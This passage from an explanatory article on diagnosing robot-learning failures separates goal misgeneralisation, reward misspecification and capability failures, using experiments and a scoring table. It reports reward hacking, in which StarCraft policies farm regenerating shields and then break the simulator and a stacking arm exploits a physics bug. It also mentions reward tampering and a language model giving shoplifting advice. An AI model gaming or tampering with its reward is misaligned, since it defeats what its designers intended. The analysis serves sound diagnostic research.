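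Two further checks ruled out simpler explanations. The problem also appeared in unmodified training tasks, so the new scenes did not cause it. When asked for the blue block in those tasks, five of six policies never moved it first in 100 runs. The policies also generally had the necessary movements, since nine of the ten could usually complete at least nine of the ten related training tasks. In the three training tasks examined, the policies favoured the object that was handled first in the demonstrations. Each of these tasks had only one goal, so the policies had never needed the instruction to choose between objects. This fits goal misgeneralisation fairly well, although two of the policies did learn to follow colour instructions from the same demonstrations.

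Swapping the positions of the target and a distractor shows whether a policy tends to go to a particular place or a particular object. Li and colleagues tested two instructions in each of two layouts, with a red and a blue object swapped between them. The policy Motus succeeded in 40% of individual trials, but it followed both instructions in only 1 of 40 pairs of trials with the same layout, compared with 29 of 40 for π0.5. Motus also generates a video of its predicted behaviour. All 77 readable videos showed the arm approaching the object it later touched, and in 46 of them that was the wrong object. The fact that a robot acts as it predicted is therefore no evidence that it has the right goal.

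Removing the distractor can reveal a skill that the robot was not using. When Fang, Feng and colleagues removed the familiar object, the share of rollouts in which the gripper touched the named object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. The robot also had fewer objects to choose from, which may explain part of this gain.

None of these tests shows why a robot chose the wrong object. It may have ignored the instruction or failed to recognise the object. In a small experiment, Li and colleagues had a separate vision-language agent choose the target and a policy called DM0.5 carry out the movement. In three scenes, the number of states in which the robot followed every instruction rose from 0 of 10 to 7, 6 and 3 of 10. So DM0.5 could often do the task once another system had chosen the object, but this result covers only one policy in simulation. Negated, empty and swapped instructions are also very basic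 tests, according to *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026). Instructions that involve several objects and actions would give stronger evidence that a policy ignores language.

If the robot was trained on a reward, engineers also need to score the changed rollouts with that reward. Otherwise they may learn that the robot follows the steel handle but not whether the reward encourages this.

### Cases that fit more than one row

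Some rewards don't cover situations that never came up in training, such as the grid-world reward whose designer had not thought of lava. If the robot drives through lava and the written reward has no penalty for it, the proxy stays high while the true reward falls. Langosco and colleagues would call this misspecification, because they reserve goal misgeneralisation for policies that score poorly on the training reward. Shah and colleagues ask whether the feedback during training was correct. The feedback was correct here because no training map contained lava, so their account allows the same robot to count as a case of goal misgeneralisation.

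Telling the failures apart is even harder when the reward comes from people. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a 2022 language model tuned on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. They leave open which failure this was. If the raters would have preferred that answer, the reward was wrong. If they had rated answers to hardly any such requests, the model may have misgeneralised from harmless ones.

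A practical test is to continue training the robot in a simulation of the new conditions with the reward unchanged. The steel-handle robot, rewarded by its sensor, should start to open the middle drawer, but nothing in the lava robot's reward would push it to change its behaviour. The test can mislead if the robot never tries the right behaviour, because the reward then cannot reinforce it.

Exploited simulator bugs are also hard to identify because they can look like capability failures on a physical robot. Suppose an arm presses a cube so hard into a simulated table that a physics error throws it onto a block. The reward and the simulator's record both count a successful stack. On a physical table the cube stays where it is, both scores fall, and the arm's pushing looks disordered, although the policy learned exactly what the simulator rewarded. A person watching the simulation, or a test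 in a second simulator with different physics, could reveal the problem earlier.

Researchers classify simulator bugs differently. Ngo and colleagues treat them as reward misspecification. Dharna and colleagues distinguish gaming the reward from breaking the intended limits of the environment, and one of their cases includes both. A StarCraft II training environment rewarded policies for damaging enemy shields, which regenerate. The policies let the shields recover so that they could damage them again, and after the researchers fixed this, the policies found a way to break the simulator itself. "Deep Reinforcement Learning" lists simulator bugs as a separate failure and suggests checking whether a scripted policy can reproduce the behaviour. This check is useful because a bug that a fixed script can trigger needs to be fixed in the simulator, however it is classified.

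The stacking policy that Luo and colleagues tuned with Robometer is harder to classify because it already chose cubes mainly by position before this tuning. The tuning then made wrong stacks much more common when the decoy was in the second position. That increase was reward hacking, since tuning on true success removed the wrong stacks.

When the target was in the second position, Robometer training removed the wrong stacks and raised success to 88%. If the tuned policy still chooses by position, it will stack the decoy when someone swaps the cubes. Robometer scored such stacks higher on average than correct ones, so the cause would be a misspecified reward that training had not exposed. A policy tuned on true success in the same placement could make the same mistake after the swap, but it would receive a reward of 0, so the failure would be goal misgeneralisation.

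A robot that keeps learning while it works has no clear boundary between training and new conditions. Shah and colleagues describe a simulated policy that earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. As the policy became good at chopping, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to limit its chopping. The researchers count everything the policy has experienced up to a given moment as training and regard the near-empty forest as a new condition that the policy itself created.

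Even the broad categories can overlap. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that reward tampering, in which a system interferes with how its reward is produced, can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. In the diagnostic table, a robot that tampered with its reward during training would count as reward hacking.

### What counts as a low score

Diagnosing a particular robot requires a fixed standard for bad performance, and the choice of standard can change the diagnosis. Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackable rewards avoids the need for one by comparing two policies. Marklund and colleagues review several options besides the best possible performance. The worst possible performance is that of a robot trying to do harm, which is rarely the concern. Random movement may leave a room almost unchanged or wreck it, depending on what is in the room. Under Laidlaw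 and colleagues' definition, which Marklund and colleagues discuss, a policy is reward hacking if it does better than a chosen reference policy on the proxy reward but worse on the true reward.

The trials of the drawer policies on a physical arm show how much this matters. The table gives the total score per 100 trials if a success earns 1 point and a wrong-object failure loses some number of points. A robot left switched off would score 0.

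| Points lost per wrong-object failure | Initial policy | Trained with Robometer | Trained with completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | −6.7 | 10.0 |

If there is no penalty for pulling the wrong drawer, training with Robometer improved the robot. With a penalty of half a point, training made the robot worse than before, though still better than no robot. With a penalty of a full point, the trained robot is worse than no robot. The policy trained with completion scores higher than the Robometer policy in every row, so the Robometer policy looks bad at every penalty if the completion policy is the reference. These totals are imprecise because they come from only 120 trials per condition, but even with perfect data the engineers would have to set the penalty and choose the reference.

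A robot can also make things worse than they would have been without it without causing a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a robot that knocks over a vase.

### Choosing a repair

The diagnosis matters because each fault needs a different repair. In CoinRun, the reward was already correct, so improving it would not have helped, but varying the coin's position did. If a robot's camera score rewards opening any drawer, training on more varied cabinets would not correct the score and might give the robot more chances to open an easier drawer. Even for goal misgeneralisation, more data helps only if it introduces the relevant variation, as Gerigk and colleagues note of shortcut learning. A thousand extra cabinets with a steel handle on the middle drawer would still not separate the handle from the position.

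Improving the robot's skills is the right response to a capability failure, but it can make a wrong goal more harmful. Ngo and colleagues give the example of a policy that plans with a learned model of its actions' effects and a learned estimate of reward. Predicting those effects more accurately usually reduces incompetent behaviour, but if the reward estimate is biased, it also makes the policy better at pursuing the wrong outcome.

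Shah and colleagues advise making sure the training reward is well specified before trying to prevent goal misgeneralisation. This order makes sense for robots too, since retraining in more varied conditions on a faulty reward could teach the robot new ways of hacking it. But a robot can have both faults, and correcting the reward may leave an old behaviour in place if the training scenes still never penalise it. Engineers who repair the stacking reward should therefore swap the cubes and test the robot again.
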